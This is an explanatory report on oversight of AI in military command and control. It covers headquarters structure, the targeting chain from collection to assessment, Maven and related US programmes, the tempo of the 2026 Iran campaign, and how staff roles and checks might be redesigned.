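# Checks and Balances for AI-Enabled Military Command and Control

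## Command and control, and where AI enters it

Command and control (C2) is the system by which a military commander decides what forces should do and directs them in doing it. It consists of the commander and staff, their legal authority to give orders, the procedures they use to plan, and the networks that carry reports in and orders out. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to this system to sort intelligence, describe a situation, nominate targets and draft plans. The software can save a staff a great deal of work, but it can also make errors that a busy staff does not notice. Checks and balances, in this setting, are the people, rules, tests and outside bodies that can catch such errors.

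Official definitions of C2 differ in emphasis. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) defines it as the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing and coordinating forces, plus the implementation of their orders. The US definition, given in NIST's glossary entry *Command and Control*, also starts with a commander's authority but adds the personnel, equipment, communications and facilities through which the commander works. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress, describes C2 as the way the US Department of Defense (DOD) makes operational decisions, and breaks it into five variables: who, what, when, where and how. Communications systems belong under "how". Buying an AI system also changes how an armed force commands, but the force must still decide who may act on the system's output.

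### Command as distinct from control

NATO describes command as an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that joins authority to personal responsibility and accountability. Part of the authority is legal and comes with the appointment. A commander has to earn the rest through credibility and demonstrated competence. Control means checking that an operation is going as intended and correcting it in time if it isn't, which a staff often does on the commander's behalf. For example, a general exercises command by choosing to hold a river crossing rather than counter-attack, and will answer for the losses. Officers exercise control when they notice that a bridging unit is short of fuel and reroute a convoy.

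American usage is similar but emphasizes communication more. Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* treats command as the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates, and control as the direction that conveys the commander's decisions and intent to the force.

The distinction matters for AI because so much of control consists of handling information. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, expected AI to affect control first and command to remain mainly human for the time being. They did not expect this division to last. They compared AI to a car's anti-lock brakes and stability control. The driver commands the car until it starts to slide, and then the systems take over until it is stable again. AI in a headquarters could come to constrain a commander in the same way.

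### Inside a headquarters

A joint headquarters directs forces from more than one service. In NATO's model, the commander usually has three principal advisers. The chief of staff coordinates the staff's work. The political adviser covers alliance policy and relations with governments and international organisations. The legal adviser covers international law and the rules of engagement, which govern when and how force may be used. Below them, the staff divides into numbered branches, each prefixed with "J" for "joint".

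| Branch | Main responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| J1 | Personnel and administration |
| J2 | Intelligence, including the preparation of target folders |
| J3 | Current operations, including the coordination of fires and targeting |
| J4 | Logistics |
| J5 | Plans for future operations |
| J6 | Communications and information systems |
| J7 | Training and lessons learned |
| J8 | Budget and finance |
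| J9 | Cooperation with civilian bodies |

Commanders can vary the pattern. Some merge J3 with J5, and NATO now lists a J10 for strategic communications. Work also constantly crosses between branches. For example, a J2 cell first assembles a folder on a proposed target and submits it for validation. Trained J2 staff may estimate the likely harm to civilians and match a weapon to the target. J3 coordinates the strike with other activity, and the legal adviser can advise on the rules. Several people therefore have a chance to object before anyone fires.

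NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) divides planning into seven sequential steps: initiation, analysis of the mission, development of possible courses of action, analysis of those courses, validation and comparison, the commander's decision, and the writing of the full plan. While analysing the courses of action, the staff may wargame each one by playing out a friendly action, the adversary's reaction and the counter-action, and then correct any weaknesses they find. As a rule of thumb, when headquarters plan one after another, each should use no more than a third of the available time to reach its commander's decision, leaving the rest for subordinates' planning. Staffs should also consider how far, and where, to use AI and machine learning in decision-making, according to an annex on future planning.

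Command and control happens at three levels. At the strategic level, military leaders set objectives under political direction. At the operational level, commanders plan and run campaigns to achieve those objectives, and at the tactical level, units fight individual engagements. Balis and O'Neill thought AI would probably work better at the lower two levels, because strategic data are ambiguous and good strategic outcomes are hard to specify.

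NATO's philosophy for linking the levels is mission command. A commander states the intended result and the reason for it, supplies the resources, and leaves subordinates to choose the method. Superiors exercise as little control as the situation and the subordinates' experience allow. They accept that subordinates will make mistakes, but remain responsible for what their subordinates do. AI can give junior commanders information that only their seniors used to have, which favours delegation. But it also gives the seniors a detailed view of the front line, which, as Balis and O’Neill warned, makes it more tempting for them to take over.

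### Three kinds of military AI

An *AI decision-support system* sorts information, describes a situation, nominates targets or proposes plans for a human who decides. Examples include the Maven Smart System, a US platform for combining battlefield data, and Israel's Gospel. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen, describes Gospel as combining data from drones, satellites and other sensors to inform commanders who must make rapid targeting decisions.

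An *AI agent* carries out several steps towards a goal by itself, using other software. Agents in Thunderforge, a programme of DOD's Defense Innovation Unit, support mission planning and simulation at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe, according to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), which also promotes an e-book by the vendor Scale AI. Other agents would act on the adversary directly. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents that show the US military trying to deploy autonomous agents for hacking.

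An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. The Ukrainian-made Saker Scout drone can work this way. It uses machine learning to recognise objects and can navigate by sight when the enemy jams satellite positioning. Trabucco and Larsen cite reports that Ukraine has used it in fully autonomous mode. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found no agreement within the US government on what "autonomous weapons" means as DOD puts more AI into its arsenal.

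These labels overlap, since "agent" describes how software works and "decision support" describes who decides. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that fits both. Much military AI use fits none of the three labels clearly. GenAI.mil, DOD's general-purpose AI service, has reached 1.5 million users (Nichols, 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). A logistics officer who asks a chatbot to condense a dozen supply reports for the morning briefing is using AI in command and control, even though nobody bought the chatbot as a C2 system.

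### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human *in the loop* cannot act until a person approves. If the human is *on the loop* instead, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

Missile defence is the usual example of the second arrangement. Most defensive systems can detect and destroy an incoming missile without human intervention, because the engagement happens too fast for even an experienced operator to manage. Balis and O'Neill point out that these systems operate within narrow limits and only after rigorous testing. Even so, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft in 2003. The military then put people back into part of the decision, but Patriot went on to shoot down another friendly aircraft. Involving a person did not guarantee that they had the time or information to recognise the mistake.

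Both terms fit machines that act better than they fit decision-support software. Gospel always has a human in the loop, since a commander makes the targeting decision, but the software has already combined the data on which that commander relies. Balis and O'Neill asked whether a lethal decision based on data that algorithms have "mined, sifted and interpreted" really involves more human agency than one a machine carries out entirely. They left the question open, and the term "in the loop" does not settle it, because a person can approve a decision without knowing much about what it rests on.

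### What counts as a check

A check is any person, rule, test or body able to detect, stop or correct a bad decision. For example, a lawyer who first sees a target list after a strike cannot stop that strike, but the lawyer's findings may correct the next one. Checks on military AI fall into four kinds, according to where they act.

Checks *within the decision* operate in the headquarters, case by case. They include the analyst who questions a target folder, the legal adviser, the wargame that exposes a flaw in a plan, and the commander who says no. Most of these checks are older than AI, but they stop being independent of one another once everyone is reading the same software's output.

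Checks *on the technology* include testing before use, limits on the tasks a unit may use a system for, and monitoring for drift, which is a change in a model's performance caused by changes in its inputs, its surroundings or the model itself. These checks can reveal a fault that recurs across thousands of cases but looks like bad luck in any single case.

Checks *on suppliers* are contract terms, rights to inspect and test, and a practical ability to switch providers. They matter wherever a private company builds and updates the model and the military only uses it.

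Courts, legislatures, auditors and independent investigators provide checks *from outside the chain of command*, the line of authority from the most senior commander to the most junior. These checks tend to be slow, but they are valuable because the commander whose decision is in question cannot overrule them.

Suppose a model starts to mistake farm vehicles for rocket launchers after an update. An alert analyst might reject one bad target nomination without investigating further. Someone tracking error rates would see the pattern, and a contract requiring the supplier to announce updates would have prompted a retest before any nomination reached the analyst. If all these checks failed, an outside inquiry could still find out why.

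### The proposition, and why more human control was not enough

The claim examined here comes from Balis and O'Neill's June 2022 paper. They argued that armed forces must arrange the whole C2 system so that commanders benefit from using AI in their decisions, but with "appropriate checks and balances" that keep the risk acceptable. They placed this under trust in the organisational ecosystem, the last of five "trust points" in their framework. In their view, armed forces that add AI without changing the organisation will only digitise what their staffs already do.

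The two halves of that sentence are in tension. Traditional hierarchies are slow partly because each layer assures and authorises information before releasing it, so a force that removes layers to gain speed also removes checks. Someone also needs the authority to decide how much risk is "acceptable".

Balis and O'Neill's argument is reasoned, but nobody had tested it as a whole. They drew on existing literature and interviews between September 2021 and February 2022, and built on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company. They largely set aside ethical and legal questions and considered only narrow AI, which is built for a specific task. The general-purpose chatbots and planning agents now in military use came after their study.

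The established answer to worries about military AI was "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real control over what the machine does. Balis and O'Neill judged this no longer adequate, for several reasons. AI can determine what information reaches people without revealing what it has left out, so a person may control the final choice but not what shaped it. Asking the system to explain its output only partly helps, since a compelling explanation can be false. In missile and cyber defence there may be no time for human approval, and when one side speeds up its decisions, the other comes under pressure to do the same. The supervisor may also lack the expertise to find a weakness in the AI, and then another part of the organisation has to find it. Finally, closer oversight of the technology does not address people misusing it, by accident or on purpose.

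These reasons matter more in some situations than in others. Lack of time is decisive when defending against a hypersonic missile, but much less so when planning a campaign. Even NATO's air operations typically run on a 72-hour cycle with 48 hours for planning, which is enough time for a good deal of human review if the staff chooses to do it. Filtered information is a problem at any speed, and extra time helps only a reviewer who can see the underlying evidence. Balis and O'Neill still allowed that in some cases human oversight may be the only protection against a system that is biased, inscrutable or badly regulated.

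## How AI changes the path from information to order

Before a commander can order a strike, someone has to notice a possible target, work out what it is, weigh it against other targets and find a way to attack it. Headquarters divide this work differently, but nine stages cover most of it. The table shows the stages for a target, and a staff planning a supply convoy goes through much the same sequence.

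| Stage | Input | What the AI does | Output | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Questions to answer, available sensors | Suggests where to point drones and satellites | Images, intercepts, reports | Returns to familiar places and misses new ones |
| Fusion | Data in many formats | Matches reports about the same place or object | A shared map | Joins unrelated things, or keeps an outdated entry |
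| Detection | Images and other fused data | Marks and labels objects | Labelled detections | False alarm, miss or wrong label |
| Nomination | Detections and intelligence reports | Gathers the evidence and drafts an entry | A proposed target | Treats a resemblance as an identification |
| Ranking | All proposed targets, the commander's priorities | Sorts them | An ordered list | Puts an important target with weak evidence at the top |
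| Proposed courses of action | A target, available forces and weapons | Pairs the target with a weapon and drafts options | A few options | Omits a constraint that nobody entered, or the option of waiting |
| Approval | Options and supporting evidence | Summarises the evidence | Yes, no or a request for more | The commander approves a summary that has lost the doubts |
| Execution | An order | Passes it to a unit and tracks progress | A strike | The scene has changed since approval |
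| Assessment | Footage and damage reports | Compares before and after | A damage estimate, new nominations | Records success because a building fell, though it was the wrong building |

Each stage works on what earlier stages produced, so early errors carry into later ones. If five automated steps in a row each get 95% of cases right, with independent errors and no corrections in between, only about 77% of cases come through all five without an error. Uncertainty also tends to get lost between stages. For example, an analyst writes "possible rocket store", the database has a category for "rocket store", and the briefing map shows a rocket icon. Software can preserve the uncertainty by passing a confidence score from stage to stage, but the score has to be accurate. Balis and O'Neill cite a US Air Force targeting AI that appeared to succeed 90% of the time but actually succeeded closer to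 25% of the time. They also point out that a staff can verify the location of vehicles much more easily than an adversary's intentions.

The Maven Smart System covers most of this chain. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and mark each with a yellow box. In the same interface, a user can select a target, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Maven also recommends weapons based on stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike, according to press reports collected in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list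 within minutes, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

### One suspected site, handled twice

Suppose a farming cooperative rents a walled compound outside a town, and a drone films lorries unloading long crates of irrigation pipe there at night. Judging only by the footage, the crates could hold rockets.

In a conventional headquarters, an analyst gets the recording the next morning and has to watch most of it to find the lorries. This is tedious, but the analyst also sees twenty people arrive on bicycles at seven o'clock, some with children. The analyst then phones the signals cell, which has intercepted a military radio in the area, and plots the radio's position by hand. It is 600 metres from the compound. Plotting by hand produces its own mistakes, but it forces someone to look at both positions.

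If the analyst still suspects rockets, a J2 cell builds a target folder and submits it for validation. That takes a day, and in the meantime another drone films the lorries delivering pipe to a field. The folder also competes for one of perhaps forty places on the next list, where better-documented targets take priority. Finally, the planners, the J3 officer and the legal adviser, none of whom have seen the footage, each ask the analyst to explain what the site is.

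Only validation and legal advice exist to catch errors. The other checks are side effects of slow work and separate offices, and they protect people only when somebody looks. CSIS notes that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. A day's delay might also have let the enemy move the crates if they had held rockets.

When an AI-enabled staff watches the same compound, a vision model marks the lorries and crates within a minute. The analyst opens a twenty-second clip, confirms that the objects marked as crates are crates, and never sees the people arrive on bicycles. Because the analyst no longer watches the surroundings, the staff may miss civilians unless someone has also set the software to search for them.

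The system links the radio to the compound because both fall inside the same search radius. The 600-metre gap is still in the data, but nobody has to plot it, so the staff will notice it only if the screen shows it. Good software could improve on the conventional staff by flagging such gaps in every nomination, including those reviewed by a tired analyst.

A language model drafts the target folder in seconds, so the site is on the target list before the next drone passes over. The staff loses the chance to correct mistakes that another pass might have revealed. A rule requiring a second look at any site that is unlikely to move would restore that chance, but it would slow the process somewhat.

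Competition for places on the list also weakens. A staff that can process hundreds of nominations does not need to drop a poorly supported one for lack of room, and a ranking by military importance will put a "rocket store" near the top even if the evidence is poor. A separate score for strength of evidence could filter out weak nominations, as limited space used to. The planners, the J3 officer and the legal adviser still give their approvals, but each now reads the same drafted summary and has less time for each case, so three approvals may provide little more of a check than one.

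The crew of an attacking aircraft may still see the bicycles in the compound through their own sensors, but a cruise missile strike doesn't allow this last check. After the strike, software compares two images and records a destroyed building. Unless someone asks why nothing inside exploded, the next compound with long crates may go onto the list as well. Old data can cause the same kind of mistake, as a preliminary US assessment found after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

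The second headquarters has become more *tightly coupled*, to use the sociologist Charles Perrow's term. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) applies his theory to military AI. A loosely coupled organisation, such as a university, usually has time to notice a failure and recover from it. In a tightly coupled one, steps follow one another so quickly that a failure can spread before anyone responds. Removing delay therefore changes how the organisation fails, even if each piece of software is more accurate than the person who used to do the work.

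### Design choices

How many of these incidental catches survive depends partly on whether information reaches commanders only when they ask for it. Traditionally, commanders state what they need to know and the staff directs collection to match. This keeps the staff focused on the commander's purpose, but it can also produce little more than confirmation of what the commander already believes. Balis and O'Neill describe commanders who demand new intelligence when the first reports contradict their preconceptions.

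The alternative is to push findings to commanders who have not asked for them. Agent Network, a new set of tools from the DOD, which now also calls itself the Department of War, works this way. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project. Palantir, which builds Maven, and a newer firm called Lumbra supply the technology.

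According to the announcement, Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. That is true of the final choice, but if agents go through five hundred findings and present four options, they have already done much of the selecting. A push system, which sends information without being asked, can show a commander something useful and unexpected. However, it needs to keep a record of what it left out, and someone needs the time to sample that record.

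A force can automate its existing procedure step by step, or it can design a new one that assumes AI will do the work and adds people only where they are essential. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, studied the cycle by which US staffs plan daily air sorties and concluded that decision-support software could allow a fresh look at the decades-old 72-hour timeline. Automating only the drafting of target folders would leave the meetings, the handovers and most of the 72 hours in place. Designing around AI could save far more time, but a designer who works from the official diagram will see formal steps such as the validation meeting and miss informal ones such as the phone call to the signals cell.

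The same study found that the main obstacle, more than building the software, was access to data, which units often keep in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets. The person who maintains a spreadsheet often knows which figures are out of date, and that knowledge isn't passed on with the file. Cameron Stanley, DOD's chief digital and AI officer, has said that his office supplies the algorithms and the operational staffs then "reconstruct" their process around them.

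Finally, a force can choose software that does one fixed job or models that do many. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts the narrow systems that DOD has fielded for years, which stay the same, with generative models, which keep changing. A staff can measure how often a vehicle detector mistakes a tractor for a launcher, but it is much harder to give an error rate for a model that summarises reports, drafts plans and answers lawyers' questions. The general model can also handle questions that nobody anticipated when the force bought it, which is its advantage over the narrow system.

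Agents widen the range further because they act on several systems in turn. Supporters writing for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argue that planning agents could take account of constraints across land, sea, air and other domains, and reduce groupthink. The reduction in groupthink is doubtful if every agent runs on the same underlying model. U.S. Army researchers are testing COA-GPT, in which soldiers sketch on a shared map to show agents what they intend. The system lets researchers swap components without rebuilding it, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

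AI agents are harder to control when everyone can build them. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, one DOD intelligence security official welcomed the opportunities but said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was not directly involved in Agent Network, so the remark is about the wider spread of agents in DOD.

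### Maven and Next Generation Command and Control in late 2026

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to analyse drone video with AI. According to Lawfare, a US national-security publication, special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. An algorithm later detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed, but more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at that stage.

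The Maven Smart System grew out of this project and now combines such detections with many other kinds of data. According to CSIS, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was using it to draw on 179 sources by 2024. DOD's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Staff no longer have to move information between those systems by hand, so they have fewer chances to notice when two systems disagree.

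Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, according to a senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Training has had to catch up, and the Army has been developing a standard eight-hour course for operators (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).

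DOD's leaders clearly intend to keep the system. In March 2026 the deputy secretary ordered that by the end of September it become a *program of record*, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. DOD also requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform for fiscal year 2027. It is less clear how well the commands have integrated the system. Sources told DefenseScoop in August that DOD had disclosed little about progress beyond "fragmented deployments" (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). In November, after President Trump ordered the office that runs Maven renamed, experts urged it to share as much with the public as it used to (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

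Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's own programme, is at an earlier stage. It aims to give units a single network that speeds up decisions and keeps communications working under fire (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). Army leaders describe the purpose of AI in NGC2 as "human decisions at machine speed" (U.S. Army, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*).

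Two divisions experimented with prototypes of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) for more than a year, and the Army then tested the system in the Mojave Desert in the summer of 2026. By September, III Armored Corps in Texas was receiving a baseline version, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). It was the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a new, consolidated fielding process. The Army also planned to synchronise two divisions through the system by the end of the year, in work led by the defence company Anduril, according to *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end* (Williams, 2026).

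The Army is still expanding the software. In October it awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). A week later, the commander responsible for fielding NGC2 said the timetable would depend on funds (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Units on the new system will therefore work beside units on the old ones for some time.

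### The tempo of the Iran campaign

The largest known use of Maven in combat was in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. People arguing about military AI often cite two figures from the campaign: 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

Two days into the campaign, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a briefing that US forces had struck "more than 1,000 targets", counting Israel's operations separately. This first figure appears in the Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Caine gave the second figure in April, again counting targets, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). The phrase "13,000 strikes" is imprecise because one target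 may need several attacks. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) also lists more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April.

The pace fell after the first day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) reports about 6,000 targets struck, or roughly 460 a day. The remaining 7,000 or so took 25 days, at about 280 a day. A force can strike most quickly when it has prepared its target list in advance, and Caine credited months and sometimes years of planning against these targets. He did not mention AI in his prepared remarks.

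That makes the first-day figure weak evidence of what Maven can do. CSIS describes it as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. Neither account separates the software's contribution from the effects of earlier planning or the number of aircraft and missiles available. An initial Washington Post report, reprinted in The News as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), relied on three people familiar with the system and credited Maven with real-time targeting and prioritisation.

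Of the 13,000 targets, Caine classed 4,000, or about 105 a day, as dynamic, meaning that they appeared when aircraft were already in the air. No staff could have prepared folders on them months earlier. Usage figures also suggest that the software did substantial work. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% in one month, and that language models processed about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text, on one peak day. DOD declined to provide specific examples of what the models produced.

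Kane and Chaudhry also cite a claim from the book *Project Maven* that the programme can now raise the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. That is five times the number US forces reported striking on the busiest day for which Caine gave a figure.

### The case for speed, and its limits

A mobile missile launcher may fire and leave within minutes, so even an excellent decision to attack it is useless an hour later. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Maven's evolution has cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from hours to minutes or less, which can save lives when the target is a launcher.

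Speed can also help with slower decisions if it reduces the time spent gathering data. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software took over the gathering, analysts could spend several times longer on judgement and the force would still decide sooner. This is a better argument for AI than the number of targets struck, but it holds only if commanders let analysts use some of the saved time for judgement.

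Critics reply that faster decisions are not necessarily better. Military writers often describe decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, an idea from the American strategist John Boyd, and assume that the side that completes the loop faster will win. *Automating the OODA loop* argues that this misreads Boyd, who gave most weight to orientation, in which people use experience, culture and new information to make sense of what they observe. In the example of the compound, software speeds up the observation of long crates. Knowing that local farmers lay pipe at this time of year is part of orientation, which faster detection does not improve.

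The article finds automation most useful where the information is good and the judgement is precise and fairly predictable. That includes comparing aircraft by fuel and distance, but not deciding why lorries came at night. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* raises a broader concern that, as AI tools become normal across defence, organisations may give up human consideration for speed without deliberately choosing to.

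In Maven's best-known test, conducted during exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The gain in productivity is impressive, but it does not settle the argument, because the comparison does not show whether the smaller cell identified its targets more accurately. Stanley hopes that humans and machines will catch each other's mistakes.

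Judging from the Iran figures, a force could give people time to do so for many of its targets. About 9,000 of the 13,000 targets were not dynamic, and many were factories, headquarters and storage sites. Rocket launchers justify a process measured in minutes, but if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, waiting for a second drone pass and a call to someone who knows the area would usually have little downside.

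## Which headquarters structures and roles must change

Someone needs the time to recheck a suspected rocket store and the authority to delay the strike. In a conventional headquarters, several people could do this because the case passed through their offices. AI removes much of the routine work that justified those offices, so an armed force has to decide which to keep and what their staff should do. Balis and O'Neill found no consensus on how much to change. Some of the reformers they describe would keep the existing headquarters but with fewer staff and fewer layers of hierarchy, and others would abolish the staff branches, but NATO's current doctrine does neither.

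### Three designs for a headquarters

The most cautious design keeps staff branches J1 to J9 and gives each one AI tools. A logistics officer in a Polish headquarters can still call the J4 desk in an Italian one and reach someone who does the same job. Separate branches also give dissent some protection, since an intelligence chief who thinks a site is a farm does not work for the operations chief who wants to strike it.

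But work still queues at every boundary between branches. Balis and O'Neill compare speeding up the current system to tuning a car built for 70 miles an hour to do 100, which strains both the vehicle and the driver. In a headquarters, the strain falls on any office that still works by hand. If J2 goes from 20 nominations a day to 200 and the legal office stays the same size, each nomination gets a tenth of the legal attention it did before.

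A flatter headquarters has fewer levels and fewer people, and its cells share information directly instead of sending it up one branch of the hierarchy and down another. Balis and O'Neill think headquarters will probably take this form, because companies have found that it suits AI better than a tall hierarchy does. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since companies don't have to run their head offices under attack. But the threat of attack is also a reason to shrink, because a large headquarters is easy to find. They describe a network of small, dispersed forward headquarters linked to protected functions in the rear, which would be harder for an enemy to disable.

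AI saves fewer staff than an organisation chart suggests. A post staffed around the clock needs at least two people on 12-hour shifts, and more to cover leave. Faster work may also turn planning into a continuous 24-hour cycle and give front-line units more data to process and more direction to act on. In the American exercise, about 20 people did the targeting work of 2,000, but targeting is only one of a headquarters' many functions. Balis and O'Neill doubt that armed forces will cut staff as far as the technology permits. Headquarters keep spare people partly to make up for human mistakes, and they will need some to make up for the AI's mistakes too.

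The most radical design dissolves the branches and groups people around an outcome. A cell responsible for keeping a port open might contain an intelligence analyst, an engineer, a lawyer, a customs official and a data specialist, who would stay with the problem from the first report to the final assessment. Supporters of this design want to remove the information boundaries between branches and also reject the idea of a solo commander at the top of a pyramid. The design makes most sense where soldiers share the work with civilian agencies. Its weakness is that analysts share a boss and a goal with planners, which gives them more reason to keep quiet about doubts. Analysts spread across a dozen cells also have fewer colleagues who can tell them when their work is poor.

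No single design is likely to work best everywhere. *Command and Control in the Future* (Lucas, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe study for the UK Ministry of Defence, concluded that Britain's tasks and partners vary too much for one monolithic C2 organisation. It lists the trade-off between efficiency and resilience among the dilemmas that any design has to settle. Removing a layer nearly always improves efficiency. The table shows what tends to be lost with the layer and what a force could put in its place.

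| What the reform removes | The check that goes with it | A possible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A headquarters between the front-line brigade and the corps | Officers outside the brigade's own fight compare its requests with its neighbours' | A duty officer at corps who samples requests and can hold one |
| The separate intelligence branch | A chief who does not answer to the operations staff | A senior intelligence officer outside the cell who writes the analyst's performance report |
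| The handover from plans to operations | New readers ask what the plan assumes | A reader who did not help write the plan, and a list of assumptions with a time to recheck each |
| The watchkeepers who merge incoming reports | Someone notices that two reports disagree | Software that displays conflicts, and a named person who chases them |
| The daily coordination meeting | Legal, political and logistics staff hear a proposal together | A hold that any adviser can place and every cell can see |

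All of these replacements take time, and a force that adopted every one of them would save less than the reformers promise. It would still be able to focus its checks on the cases that matter more. The old checks applied equally to every case, including trivial ones, whereas a duty officer who samples requests can concentrate on strikes near homes and leave fuel deliveries alone.

### The boundary between plans and operations

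J5 plans future operations and hands each plan to J3, which runs current ones. Suppose J5 spends Monday and Tuesday planning a river crossing for Thursday, and gives the plan to J3 on Wednesday. If software updates the map every ten minutes and drafts a new option whenever something moves, Monday's plan is out of date before the handover. J3 starts to replan by itself, so two teams are planning the same crossing from different data. Balis and O'Neill conclude that a faster-paced conflict makes the boundary between J5 and J3 obsolete.

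A headquarters could merge its planning and current operations branches so that one team takes the plan from first draft to execution. But the boundary between the branches keeps people who are planning next month's operations from being pulled into tonight's, which usually take priority in a merged cell. A headquarters that merges them could set aside a few planners whom nobody may use for current operations without the chief of staff's consent.

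The headquarters also needs a rule about when to change an order. A battalion that takes four hours to brief its companies and move them cannot carry out an order that changes every hour, however good each version is. AI lets the headquarters produce a new version with little effort, but the battalion still needs as much time to act on it. A reasonable rule would let the staff reissue an order only when the change affects the intended result or somebody's safety, and hold smaller improvements for the next scheduled update.

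The planning procedure may also have to change. Balis and O'Neill describe the British version, the military estimate, as logical but rather linear, and heavily dependent on the commander. They think AI may be better suited to the procedures of some other countries, where the staff does more to drive towards a solution, because software can build, compare and refine courses of action many times before the commander chooses. Björn Johansson, who co-chaired a NATO research group, cautioned them that if the decision loop gets fast enough, the people in it can no longer keep up and become monitors of decisions. They will then have to make the decisions that AI cannot, which will probably be the hardest.

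### Why one centre cannot manage every detail

AI pulls authority both upward and downward, because generals can now watch a single platoon and platoon commanders can now see the wider battle. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command to 19th-century technology. Prussian generals delegated mainly because armies had begun to move too fast, over too great a distance, for anyone to control a battle from the centre. If better networks and AI remove that obstacle, the original reason for delegating weakens. As early as the 1990s, some people predicted that digital communications would end mission command.

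W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), gave a reason to delegate that holds even when communications are reliable. His law of requisite variety applies to a controller that may face D different situations and has R different responses. If any given response would produce a different outcome in each situation, the controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D divided by R. To get the one outcome it wants in every situation, it needs at least as many responses as there are situations.

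Ten infantry companies, each of which may be advancing, stuck, short of ammunition or under attack, can be in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combined states. A headquarters with 100 prepared orders cannot reduce these to fewer than 10,486 outcomes, most of which it doesn't want. Ten company commanders with four responses each can together cover every combination, and each has to understand only one company.

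AI could in principle give the centre a million orders to choose from, but under Ashby's law communication would still limit its control, because it can't respond to differences that never reach it. To direct ten companies separately, it has to receive ten reports and send back ten orders while the enemy is jamming the network. A company commander is already on the scene and can respond to what is happening there without waiting for that exchange.

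The companies' problems often overlap, though the example assumes they are separate. If three companies need the same artillery battery, their decisions will conflict even if each is good locally, and someone above them has to choose. This suggests that the centre should decide about whatever units share and leave the rest to them. Balis and O'Neill apply Ashby to information in a similar way. The sergeant should know how each soldier is doing, while a brigade headquarters needs only a good general sense of its units' physical condition and morale, and could not cope with details about individual soldiers.

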